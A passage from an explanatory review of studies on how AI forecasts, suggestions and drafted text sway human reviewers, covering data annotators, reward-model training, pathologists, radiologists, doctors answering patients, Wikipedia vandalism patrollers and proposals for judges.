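The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about New Yorkers. When annotators worked unaided, a majority found the theme "Basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 quotes. When annotators saw GPT-4's list, a majority found it in 19. A health official reading the assisted labels would think that people mentioned data in almost one quote in ten, rather than one in 50.

Training on influenced labels can also damage a model without obviously lowering its test score. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, took about 161,000 human choices between chatbot replies, reversed some of them and trained reward models on the data. Reversing a random 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points on test choices that had not been reversed. But a reward model also has to give better replies clearly higher scores, and the smaller model's average gap between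 the scores of preferred and rejected replies halved when about 16% of the choices were reversed. For a larger model, the gap halved at about 33%.

When Wu reversed the choices on the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in score, the smaller model changed its preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the 30% with the largest difference. A displayed forecast probably sways annotators most on close calls, so its influence could do more damage than the same number of random errors. The comparison is imperfect because Wu reversed every selected choice, whereas a forecast can also lead an annotator to correct a mistake. But if the forecast is wrong, retraining on the labels it influenced helps to preserve the error.

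### Why annotators leave wrong answers in place

Workers in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues were no faster with GPT-4's suggestions, which counts against the obvious explanation for this deference, that people click through suggestions without reading them. They averaged 66 to 79 seconds per quote with suggestions and 54 seconds without. Some of the extra time was probably spent answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were, so the difference isn't good evidence that they checked more carefully.

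Workers with suggestions also did no worse on simple comprehension checks, and they reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, even as their labels moved towards answers that unaided workers had mostly not given. An organisation that asked its reviewers whether a pre-label helped them could therefore get an enthusiastic answer and learn little about how it influenced their labels.

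Without correct answers, we cannot tell which suggestions the workers should have rejected. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with known answers in *Bias in the Loop*. They recruited 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions in tables from company reports. Each screen showed an answer that was attributed to an AI but written by the researchers, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and asked whether it was correct. ("Scope 3" covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) After three opening tables, everyone judged seven more, four of which came with a wrong answer.

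Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's answer. They missed more of the AI's mistakes than the other half did, but they also rejected fewer correct answers. These effects roughly cancelled out, with accuracy at 68% when a correction was required and 66% when it wasn't. The difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics.

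In oversight, one kind of mistake can do much more harm than the other. A programmer wastes some time by wrongly rejecting a sound change to payment code, but wrongly approving a faulty one may cost customers money. A form that asks for a written explanation only when the programmer rejects a change could make wrong approvals more likely. Beck and colleagues suggest asking one group of people to judge the answers and another to correct them, so that rejecting an answer makes no extra work for the person judging it.

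A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants, on top of a £1.95 payment, had no consistent effect. A larger or more certain bonus might still work. Whether the AI's first three answers were all right or all wrong also made no clear difference.

The bonus could not help participants catch an error if they did not know the reporting rule involved. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules, compared with 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category of emissions.

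Beck and colleagues describe participants' attitudes to AI as the strongest predictor of performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. The more sceptical ones caught more of the AI's mistakes and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct answers.

Sceptics would not necessarily do better in other settings. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, and their mix of cases favoured people who reject a lot, because the model's answer was wrong on four of the seven tables. If sceptics caught 10 percentage points more of the wrong answers and rejected 5 points more of the right ones, their accuracy would be 3.6 points higher on this mix, but about 4.5 points lower if only 3% of the answers were wrong. An organisation might still prefer sceptical reviewers if missing an error would have very serious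 consequences.

All participants saw an AI answer, so the experiment has no independent verdicts for calculating a weight. It shows what makes people more or less likely to correct a machine, but not how often they would have made the same mistakes alone.

### Telling people what they chose

A false forecast would tell an annotator "you would choose reply B" when they would have chosen A. Wu's experiment on "choice blindness", the failure to notice that someone has switched the result of your choice, gives some reason to doubt that annotators would reject such a forecast at once, as they might if they knew their own preferences well.

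Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After some choices, they had to explain their decision on a page that showed one reply under the words "You selected this response as the better one." Four times per person, the page showed the reply they had rejected. Participants pointed out the switch in only 18 of the 200 cases, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never pointed one out.

One participant had to choose between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose the one about the planet Venus, and then saw the other, which wrongly described Lucifer itself as a planet. The participant praised this second explanation for giving "specific and accurate information".

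But people who did not object had not always accepted the switch. In 69 cases, the explanation described the reply they had chosen, perhaps because they remembered it and barely read the page. Another 71 explanations were too vague to match either reply. Only 42, or 21%, clearly drew on the reply the person had rejected. Across the whole study, including a final questionnaire, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the switches. Wu used language models to sort the explanations, so the exact split is less certain than the number of objections.

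Even so, most participants did not challenge a false statement about a choice they had just made. People may be even less able to challenge a false statement about a choice they have not yet made, because they have no memory to check it against. So a message such as "you would choose B" could seem plausible to an annotator who finds the two replies about equally good.

This is only indirect evidence about forecasts, because the switch came after participants had chosen. They did not get to choose again, so Wu could not measure whether the false statement would have changed their verdict or calculate how much weight they gave it. They also had only one reply in front of them, while an annotator who sees a forecast before choosing can compare both.

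A statement about the past may also be more convincing than a prediction. People expect a website to record their clicks correctly, so they might doubt their own memory before they doubt the page, but they have good reason to think a prediction could be wrong. They can also defy a prediction by choosing something else, as people did in the experiment with card designs, but they can't defy a report of a choice they have already made.

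Wu cites earlier experiments that come closer to testing influence on a later verdict. In one, false feedback about which face people had preferred carried over into their later choices. In another, secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. These results suggest that people can adopt a preference after being led to believe they already hold it. Neither experiment tested whether a prediction has the same effect.

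### When conformity spoils a label

Moving towards a pre-label does not always make a label less useful. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can have when developers train chatbots on human feedback: extending the designers' own judgement to new cases, providing independent evidence, or exercising authority on behalf of the public. The argument is about annotation in general, but it helps to explain when following a forecast does harm.

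Extension suits questions of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral. The designers don't have time to judge every case, so they want annotators to apply the designers' taste to the rest. The designers may overrule any label they dislike. If a forecast accurately predicts what the designers would say, annotators lose nothing of value by always following it. A forecast of the annotator's own verdict is less useful, because it would repeat the annotator's misunderstandings of what the designers want.

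In a similar case, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had already taught participants how the game awarded points, so they were not trying to discover participants' private opinions. Algorithms generally learned the scoring better from the influenced choices, although training people to choose by partial return made learning worse. Making people follow a formula can therefore improve labels when everyone agrees on what the labels should express.

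When annotators judge a fact, such as whether a chatbot gave the right dose of a medicine, following a well-informed model may make their labels more accurate. But their agreement is then weaker evidence that the labels are correct, as it is for a panel of reviewers who share a forecast. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, unanimous labels rose from 8% to 38%. Developers often treat agreement as a sign of quality, so this rise would look like a large gain to a developer who did not know that the annotators had seen a model's suggestions.

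Annotation can also measure what a community believes, such as whether people find a song lyric offensive, and then disagreement is part of what the developer wants to record. Suppose 60% of unaided annotators find the lyric offensive, and everyone is shown the message "reviewers like you find this offensive". If 45% of the others switch, the developer will record 78%. The forecast was right about most people, but showing it made the community look more united than it is. A separate, accurate forecast for each person would not have this effect, because those who did not find the lyric offensive would see their own view predicted.

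Conformity does the most harm when annotators are supposed to have authority. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should take a position on a politically controversial question or refuse to answer. Here the label counts because of who gives it, as a vote does. If annotators adopt the forecast, the decision comes from the developer's software rather than from them. Coyne warns that developers may claim to defer to annotators while keeping much of the control, so that the annotators seem responsible for any harm. A ballot with the voter's predicted choice already marked would raise the same objection, even if most of the predictions were right.

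In all three roles, labels used to test a model need to be independent of that model's answers. For example, a developer could reasonably let annotators correct a model's suggested labels when preparing training data about a chatbot's tone, but would still need labels made without those suggestions to test whether the chatbot had learned that tone.

When a programmer approves or rejects an AI agent's change to payment code, the verdict is evidence about whether the code is safe. It is also an exercise of authority, in a looser sense than Coyne's, because the employer has given the programmer the power to refuse. If the programmer approves the change only because the screen showed a forecast of approval, the verdict neither provides evidence about the code's safety nor exercises that authority.

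## Clinical studies: doctors shown a predicted reading, order or reply

Most software that advises doctors predicts something about the patient, such as whether a mammogram shows cancer. A few systems instead predict what the doctor will write or order. *ClinicNet* describes one that uses orders from similar past cases to predict which drugs, procedures and consultations a hospital clinician will order. This is a forecast of the clinician's verdict, although the clinician sees it as a list of suggestions. A drafted X-ray report or reply to a patient is close to such a forecast, since it is a guess at the text the doctor will sign.

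A report describes the patient, so a predicted report is also a prediction about the case. But it leaves the doctor less work than a probability does. A doctor who reads "80% chance of fluid around the lung" still has to write the report, while a doctor given a draft that already mentions the fluid only has to leave that sentence in.

### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Before some genetic tests on a tumour, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. If there are too few, the test can miss a mutation. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to make this estimate for 20 images. Two weeks later the experts judged the same images with an AI model's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The estimates came from a real model, which was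 very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

The AI's estimate is a prediction about the tissue rather than the expert's verdict, but the first round records each expert's independent verdict. In a regression predicting the experts' second estimates, their own first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. The advice also reduced the typical error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

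The 0.44 is probably too high, because no group did the second round without AI. Pathologists who look at an image again will often give a different number, and if the AI is accurate, some of those changes will be towards its estimate by chance. Suppose an expert first says 30% for a sample that is really 50% tumour, then says 45% on a fresh look. If the AI's estimate is 50%, the expert seems to have moved three-quarters of the way towards it, even if the display had no influence. The countdown makes this worse, because hurried first estimates are less reliable and so predict the second ones less well. This could explain some of the rise from 0.41 to 0.48.

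Rosbach and colleagues also used a version of the weight that always lies between 0 and 1, and it rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. This version can't detect defiance because it ignores the direction of the change. An expert who goes from 40% to 30% after seeing advice of 60% has a weight of −0.5 but scores 0.25 on this version.

One common kind of DNA sequencing requires tumour cells to make up at least 25% of the sample. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements (about 7%), an expert who had correctly judged whether the sample met this threshold when working alone switched to the AI's wrong answer. In another 29, an expert switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one. Switches towards the AI therefore caused a net loss of nine correct judgements, even though the average error fell.

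The 7% also understates how easily wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, because the 560 cases include all those where the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. If the expert was right and the AI wrong in 100 of them, for example, the rate would be 38%. These reversals were equally common with and without the countdown (19 of 280 cases each), but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 points with it and 19 without. With only 19 reversals in each condition, that difference is only suggestive.

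More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Experts who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, although they could have felt more confident because its output matched their own judgment.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

The best-known earlier experiment, published by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, found much stronger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image they saw a category that the researchers had chosen but presented as the output of a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, these suggestions were correct for the first ten images, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The Radiological Society of North America warned in a press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist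 Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), that wrong advice could seriously impair radiologists at every level of expertise.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.60 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.57 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.37 |

The last column is an estimate because it uses no unaided readings. If a reader would be right alone with probability p, and switches to a suggestion that differs from their own reading with probability w, their accuracy is p + w(1 − p) when the suggestion is right and p(1 − w) when it is wrong. The difference is w. This calculation assumes that both sets of images were equally hard and that right and wrong suggestions were equally persuasive. Under these assumptions, the inexperienced readers would have been right only 49% of the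 time alone, which may mean that one of the assumptions is wrong.

A more recent study using real software, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. On the cancers the tool had failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%, a relative drop of about 45%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (July 2026). The lack of marks could count as a prediction that nothing was wrong, although the tool displayed no such message. Readers also looked around the image slightly less, making 0.44 eye fixations per second instead of 0.47.

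False alarms had the opposite result. On healthy breasts that the tool had wrongly marked, readers correctly gave the all-clear 39% of the time, up from 21% without the tool. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, attributes this to well-calibrated scepticism about the marks. A simpler explanation may be that low scores reassured readers who were already worried. The tool marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100, and on one healthy mammogram its three marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged that image on their own, but only two did with the tool. If the scores reassured them, these readers were following the software in both cases.

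The AI made 28 mistakes in the 60 test cases, a far higher rate than a screening clinic would see, and the readers had little experience working with AI. Both could change how much they trusted it.

Less experienced doctors seem to accept false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging arteries) on 20 brain scans. When the AI wrongly reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. The contrast is striking, but it depends on very few people.

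RSNA (2025) reported an eye-tracking study in which AI support made radiologists more accurate on screening mammograms and helped them concentrate on suspicious areas. Experiments that deliberately include many wrong suggestions measure how people respond to errors, not whether the software is harmful overall. The benefit in a clinic depends on how rare those errors are.

Researchers have begun to run similar tests with large language models. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, showed breast-imaging residents (doctors training in the specialty) a numerical risk and an explicit interpretation. It counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong one as automation bias, even if the resident would have made the same mistake alone.

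A prediction can also make a doctor more confident without changing the reading. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), residents explained why they had revised their answers after seeing AI output. Those who changed only their confidence mostly said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, while those who changed the category gave mixed reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had missed.

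### Suggested orders

OrderRex, a system developed at Stanford, suggests orders from patterns in clinicians' past orders. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Physician Usage and Acceptance of a Machine Learning Recommender System*, gave 34 physicians five simulated emergency cases and randomly varied whether the suggestions were available. Physicians took about the same time either way, 6.7 minutes a case, but placed 17.1 orders with the suggestions and 15.8 without.

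The doctors placed about 8% more orders when shown a forecast of what doctors order. The researchers assigned the display at random, so it is reasonable to attribute the increase to it. The order totals don't show whether the increase would have been good for the simulated patients, because a list can remind a tired doctor of a forgotten antibiotic but can also make an unnecessary scan easier to order. The totals also don't measure how much weight the doctors gave the forecast, since two doctors can place the same number of orders and agree on none of them.

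The suggestions were better than the results of a manual search. They included 59% of the relevant orders (recall), against 41% for the manual search, and 25% of the suggested orders were relevant (precision), against 17%. Physicians liked the suggestions even though most were irrelevant. A physician can easily ignore part of an order list, so it applies less pressure than a forecast such as "you are 92% likely to approve".

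If a hospital later retrained such a system on its own records, a test that doctors had ordered because it was on the list could become a standard suggestion without anyone deciding that it should.

### Drafted replies to patients

Many hospitals now use language models to draft replies to patients' messages to their doctors. How often clinicians use these drafts varies widely. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a 2025 study at a hospital outside the English-speaking world, clinicians started from the draft for 58% of messages. When they kept more than a tenth of a draft, about 86% of its words remained in the final reply. They wrote faster but spent longer reading, so they saved no time overall.

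Doctors change even less of the clinic notes that software drafts from a recording of the visit. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) found that doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of the notes unedited. Averages for individual doctors ranged from 2% to 69%, so the median describes few of them well.

How much work it takes to replace the draft might explain much of this range. A doctor who throws away a drafted note has to write a whole new one, while a reply to a patient may be one word. An eye surgeon in *Editing with AI*, a study by Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), said that when a patient asks about swimming after surgery, "I would simply say 'no'".

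In one study, nine eye surgeons at an Indian hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another could edit a draft from GPT-4o directly, and a third could change the draft only by giving the model instructions. The surgeons who could edit directly changed 34 of the 144 drafts.

Surgeons who wrote answers from scratch averaged 90 characters, and those who directly edited a machine's drafts averaged 335. The drafts were about 357 characters long, judging by how much the edits removed. The edited answers were therefore about 92% of the way from the length of answers written from scratch to the length of the drafts, even though many of the surgeons editing them said that patients prefer short answers.

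The drafts also influenced the content of replies, which matters more than their length. One surgeon would have advised waiting two weeks before washing the hair, but left the draft's advice of one week because it was "not completely wrong". A draft seems to get some leeway. The surgeon corrected only what was unacceptable, so acceptable advice stayed in the reply even where the surgeon would have written something else. Another surgeon at the same hospital worried that the drafts "can manipulate our thinking".

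The timings may explain this. Surgeons took 52 seconds to write an answer themselves and an average of 28 seconds when they were given a draft. When they edited the draft, they took 50 seconds, so nearly all of the saving came from drafts they left unchanged. An organisation that introduces drafts to save time is relying on its reviewers to accept most of them, because a reviewer who corrects every draft saves almost no time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) compared AI replies with real ones in 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors, and similarly reports that correcting the AI may take longer than writing a reply.

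Other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer had been produced, rated the assisted answers more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch. They gave 14 harmful ratings to the unaided answers and 7 to the assisted ones. However, these were general questions with no patient's history attached, the kind a language model handles best. Surgeons answering a real patient might also have taken more care.

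In a 2025 study, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the doctors failed to fix two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one dealt with all four. Yet 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe.

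The study had no comparison group of doctors who wrote without drafts. Some of the errors were omissions, and a busy doctor might have left out the same warning when writing alone. Two-thirds is therefore the share of errors that got past review, which is what a hospital needs to know. The share caused by the drafts is smaller by an unknown amount.

### Drafted radiology reports

Radiologists often work from text that someone else has started, which makes comparisons harder. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), three readers reported on 20 chest scans, sometimes from an AI-style draft and sometimes from a standard template. The researchers had planted one to three errors in half of the drafts. The drafts cut the median reporting time from 573 to 435 seconds, and the final reports averaged 0.27 serious errors, against 0.38 with the template.

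That difference could easily be chance, and three readers are too few to establish that drafts are safe. The template described a healthy patient, with sentences such as "No pleural effusion", and the reader had to edit it to report anything abnormal. It was therefore also a draft, with the same prediction for every patient. Replacing such a template with a prediction specific to the patient may do less harm than adding a prediction to a blank page.

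*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of reporting the same 35 chest X-rays. Six radiologists in training and two medical students used free text, a form set by default to "none" or "normal", and the same form filled in by a neural network. The network was trained on the hospital's X-rays and reports, so its entries were close to a forecast of what the hospital's radiologists would say.

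The study measured accuracy as agreement with the majority of six experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Readers scored 0.58 and took 88 seconds per X-ray with free text, 0.60 and 37 seconds with the ordinary form, and 0.71 and 25 seconds with the prefilled form. The gains were largest for novices. But if the experts tended to make the same mistakes found in the hospital's past reports, readers who copied those mistakes would be scored as accurate.

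Larger studies in working hospitals also favour drafts. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (2026), junior radiologists who edited a language model's reports got an average quality score of 4.36, against 4.12 for those who wrote their own. Senior radiologists then revised every report before it reached a patient. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* describes a study across 12 American hospitals in which colleagues judged reports without knowing whether the radiologist had used a draft. Radiologists worked faster with drafts, and the quality of their reports did not fall, according to HealthDay's *Generative AI Model for Draft Radiological Reporting Improves Documentation Efficiency* (2025). The researchers did not assign the drafts at random, so the radiologists who used them may have differed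 from those who didn't.

Scrutiny can decline without average quality falling, and one study ran long enough to look for this. In *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays, each with a drafted report, in seven batches. The share of reports they approved unchanged rose from 54.6% at the start to 60.2% at the end, while reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds. The researchers, quoted in Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, interpret this as growing confidence in the AI. That confidence might be justified if the radiologists had learned which kinds of finding the model gets right, but the same trends would appear if they had simply stopped checking. Only measuring how well they caught known errors in each batch could distinguish the two explanations.

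### Good advice that doctors leave unused

In the study by Khoobi and colleagues, the network alone scored 0.81. On balance, readers' edits made the reports worse than if they had changed nothing, and readers achieved only about half of the possible improvement from 0.60 to 0.81. The instructions had described the network as a "work in progress" that might make mistakes, which may have encouraged unnecessary changes. Similarly, an "early stages" label made television viewers discount a predicted rating.

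In the mammogram experiment, too, all three groups of readers still gave a wrong category about a fifth of the time when the suggested one was right. Rosbach and colleagues describe their pathologists as reluctant to accept estimates that contradicted their own, whether or not the AI was correct. In most of these studies, more experienced doctors were less swayed by bad advice, but a doctor who is generally harder to persuade will also resist good advice.

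*Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* cites figures showing that doctors override 46% to 96% of medication alerts from rule-based systems. Many of those alerts are irrelevant, so ignoring them is often sensible. The study's own system, MedGuard, can learn what each specialty normally prescribes. It raised alerts on 2.3% of about 439,000 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 57% of the alerts. The alerts were probably accepted more often because they were rare and relevant, but the study had no comparison group, and acceptance doesn't prove that an alert was right.

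The unused reply drafts in New York are only partly relevant here, because the software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no reply, and a draft nobody needs isn't good advice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that real hospitals generally made little use of the drafts, and that doctors there nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it.

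### Whether a draft pulls harder than a prediction

Doctors kept 91% of the words in a typical visit note and 76% of the cataract drafts without any edits, while the weights on predictions about the patient were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. These figures don't establish that doctors give drafts more weight than predictions about the patient, because the share of text kept measures agreement and includes whatever the doctor would have written anyway.

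None of these studies showed the same information to some doctors as a prediction and to others as a draft. The chest X-ray study came closest. The same readers used the same form with and without the network's entries, but they never saw the network's findings beside an empty form. Adding that condition would be fairly simple. For each case, the software could randomly choose whether to show radiologists a prediction such as "80% chance of fluid around the left lung", a drafted sentence reporting the fluid, or nothing. Other trials already vary whether the doctor or the AI reads first.

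Until someone runs that experiment, the surgeons' timings are the best evidence that a draft influences doctors more than a prediction does. Ignoring a prediction takes no time, whereas rejecting a draft took the surgeons about as long as writing the answer themselves. The incentive to accept a draft should grow with the length of the text and the number of patients waiting, and it would disappear for a one-word reply.

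The wording of a draft may also matter. None of these systems told doctors "you will write this", so the doctors had no prediction about themselves to defy. The few who objected to the drafts objected to their length or medical content. A screen that reads "you are 92% likely to approve" does show reviewers a prediction about themselves, but approving and rejecting are equally easy. On effort alone, it should influence reviewers less than a drafted report influences doctors.

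## Evidence from moderation and courts

The doctors in the clinical studies had to deal with every case on their list, but volunteers who protect Wikipedia from vandalism choose which edits to check. A prediction on the screen can therefore influence both which edits they check and what they decide. Their decisions are public and provide the clearest causal evidence from a system in everyday use. The evidence from courts is less direct because, although scholars have proposed using forecasts of judges' rulings, the field data mostly concern software that predicts what defendants will do.

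### How Wikipedia flags edits

Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, and other editors can undo, or "revert", an edit by restoring the earlier version of the page. A machine-learning system called ORES gives each edit a score from 0 to 1, the estimated probability that the edit is damaging. Its developers trained it partly on edits that volunteers had labelled as damaging or not, and partly on edits by established editors, which they assumed were fine. The labelling form hid who had made each edit so that volunteers would judge only the edit itself.

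ORES partly forecasts a verdict, because it is trained to recognize edits that Wikipedia editors call damaging, and the patrollers who check recent edits are Wikipedia editors too. But it doesn't predict what a particular patroller will do, and the message on the screen is worded as a prediction about the edit.

Patrollers see that message through a tool called RCFilters, which puts a coloured dot beside edits in the list of recent changes. Yellow means "maybe damaging", orange means "likely damaging" and red means "very likely damaging". Once a patroller turns the tool on, orange and red appear by default and yellow is optional. The list also shows whether the edit came from a registered account and whether that account has a profile page.

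### Comparing edits on either side of a threshold

Flagged edits are worse on average, so patrollers would revert more of them even if the flags were invisible. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021) isolated the effect of the flags with a regression discontinuity design, using data from 23 language editions of Wikipedia.

The method works because the score is continuous while a flag is either on or off. If the orange flag appears at a score of 0.50, an edit that scores 0.51 is only slightly more likely to be damaging than one that scores 0.49, but only the first is flagged. The researchers took edits within 0.03 of each threshold and fitted one trend in the reversion rate below it and another above it. The trends account for reversions becoming more common as the score rises. At the threshold, the edits are alike except for the flag, so any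 gap between the two trends there is the flag's effect.

This works much like hiding the forecast on randomly chosen cases, but without an experiment. It assumes that nothing else changes at the threshold. That is plausible for yellow and orange, but in some language editions bots automatically revert edits that reach the red threshold, so the red results are less reliable.

The table shows the researchers' model estimates of the share of edits reverted within 48 hours in the English edition. The last column gives the weight, calculated with the usual formula by treating each flag as a forecast that the edit will be reverted.

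| Flag | Who made the edit | Reverted just below the threshold | Reverted just above it | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Anyone | 6% | 17% | 0.12 |
| Orange | Anyone | 25% | 47% | 0.30 |
| Red | Anyone | 73% | 80% | 0.27 |
| Yellow | Unregistered editors | 13.5% | 19.2% | 0.07 |
| Yellow | Registered editors | 4.6% | 14.3% | 0.10 |
| Orange | Unregistered editors | 33.5% | 50.2% | 0.25 |
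| Orange | Registered editors | 15.5% | 44.5% | 0.34 |

These effects are large for a visual cue as small as a coloured dot. The yellow flag roughly tripled the chance of reversion, even though patrollers who hadn't switched it on must have diluted the effect. The orange flag nearly doubled the chance.

Just below the threshold for an orange flag, patrollers reverted unregistered editors' edits 18 percentage points more often than registered editors' edits. Just above it, the gap was about 6 points. The flags made the treatment of the two groups more equal even though ORES itself was biased against unregistered editors, scoring their edits as more damaging than they were. Both groups were reverted more often when flagged, but the increase was larger for registered editors.

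The result reversed for another sign of inexperience, the lack of a profile page. Among registered editors, the yellow flag raised reversions from 5.6% to 18.1% for those without a profile page, but only from 4.0% to 7.4% for those with one, so the gap between the groups grew from 1.6 to 10.7 percentage points. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that flags may replace some of the clues patrollers use to judge editors and reinforce others, and that it is hard to predict which will happen.

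### Whether the extra reversions were mistakes

If the flags misled patrollers into reverting good edits, other editors should have undone more of the patrollers' reversions. TeBlunthuis and colleagues counted a reversion as controversial if someone other than the original editor or the patroller undid it. For unregistered editors, the orange flag lowered the controversial share of reversions from 3.08% to 2.81%, and the red flag lowered it from 3.33% to 2.92%. The researchers found no clear change for the yellow flag, or at any threshold for editors without profile pages.

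The flag lowered the share of reversions that were later undone, but the number undone still rose because patrollers reverted many more edits. Out of 1,000 edits by unregistered editors near the orange threshold, patrollers would revert about 335 without the flag and 502 with it. Other editors would later undo about 10 of the 335 and 14 of the 502. The flag would therefore add about 167 reversions, of which other editors would undo only about 4.

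This is good evidence that the flag didn't cause a large increase in reversions that other editors found obviously wrong, but weaker evidence that the reversions were right. Someone has to notice a bad reversion to undo it, and a newcomer who has been treated unfairly may just leave. The third person may also have seen the flag, since it appears on the lists editors use to follow pages. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence.

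### Attention and judgement

In a blog post also called *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis points out that an edit just above a threshold is more visible to patrollers and also appears more likely to be damaging. The design measures both effects together.

Suppose patrollers open half of the unflagged edits near the orange threshold and revert half of those they open, which gives the observed rate of 25%. The flag could raise this to about 47% if patrollers opened nearly all of the edits and still reverted half of them. The rate could also rise that much if they opened no more edits than before but reverted nearly all of those they opened. The records would look the same, but the flag would have helped patrollers find damage in the first case and replaced their judgment in the second.

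For the same reason, the weights in the table don't measure how far patrollers deferred to ORES. If nobody reverted an edit, a patroller may have read and accepted it, or nobody may have read it. By contrast, a programmer who has to approve or reject every change sees each one regardless of the forecast, though the forecast can still affect how carefully they read it.

Some indirect evidence suggests that attention matters a lot. TeBlunthuis believes the flags had more effect on registered editors because patrollers were already watching unregistered ones. Wang and Zhu (2022), in *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?*, applied the same method to 4 million edits in 17 language communities and found that flags had less influence in subject areas with more local editing activity. If the flags mainly helped people notice damage, they would matter less in busy subject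 areas, where more people would notice it anyway. But editors who know a subject well may also trust their own judgement more than the flags, which would produce the same pattern.

Wang and Zhu also found that large communities tended to use the tool to find the most damaging edits, while small ones used it to find any that might be damaging. Large communities may have to concentrate on the worst edits because they have so many to check. The tool's effect on the gap between registered and unregistered editors also varied between communities. An organisation therefore can't safely use a weight measured elsewhere to predict how a flag will affect its own reviewers, even if the software and screen are the same.

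Wikipedia could separate a flag's effect on attention from its effect on judgement by showing some flags only in the list of edits and others only after a patroller opens the edit. A flag that appears after opening can't affect whether the patroller opens the edit. If it raised the share of opened edits that patrollers reverted, it would have changed their judgement or their reading of the edit.

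### Showing judges their predicted rulings

In *Incremental AI*, the economist Daniel Chen (2023) proposes something much closer to a forecast of the reviewer's own verdict. He argues that courts should introduce AI gradually and appeal to judges' wish to see themselves as good decision-makers, instead of giving them software that recommends the best ruling.

Chen wants to make rulings more consistent. *Can AI Improve Asylum Decision-Making?*, Chen's slides for a talk, lists many irrelevant things that seem to influence rulings, including the weather, the time of day and the result of a football match. Judges also seem to commit the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar outcomes makes a different one more likely. This fallacy may reverse up to 5% of decisions.

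The slides propose a first stage, called "Predicted Self", in which software learns from a judge's past rulings and predicts how that judge will decide the present case. The model uses only legally relevant facts, so it should leave out the weather and football. The judge sees the prediction as a default and can depart from it.

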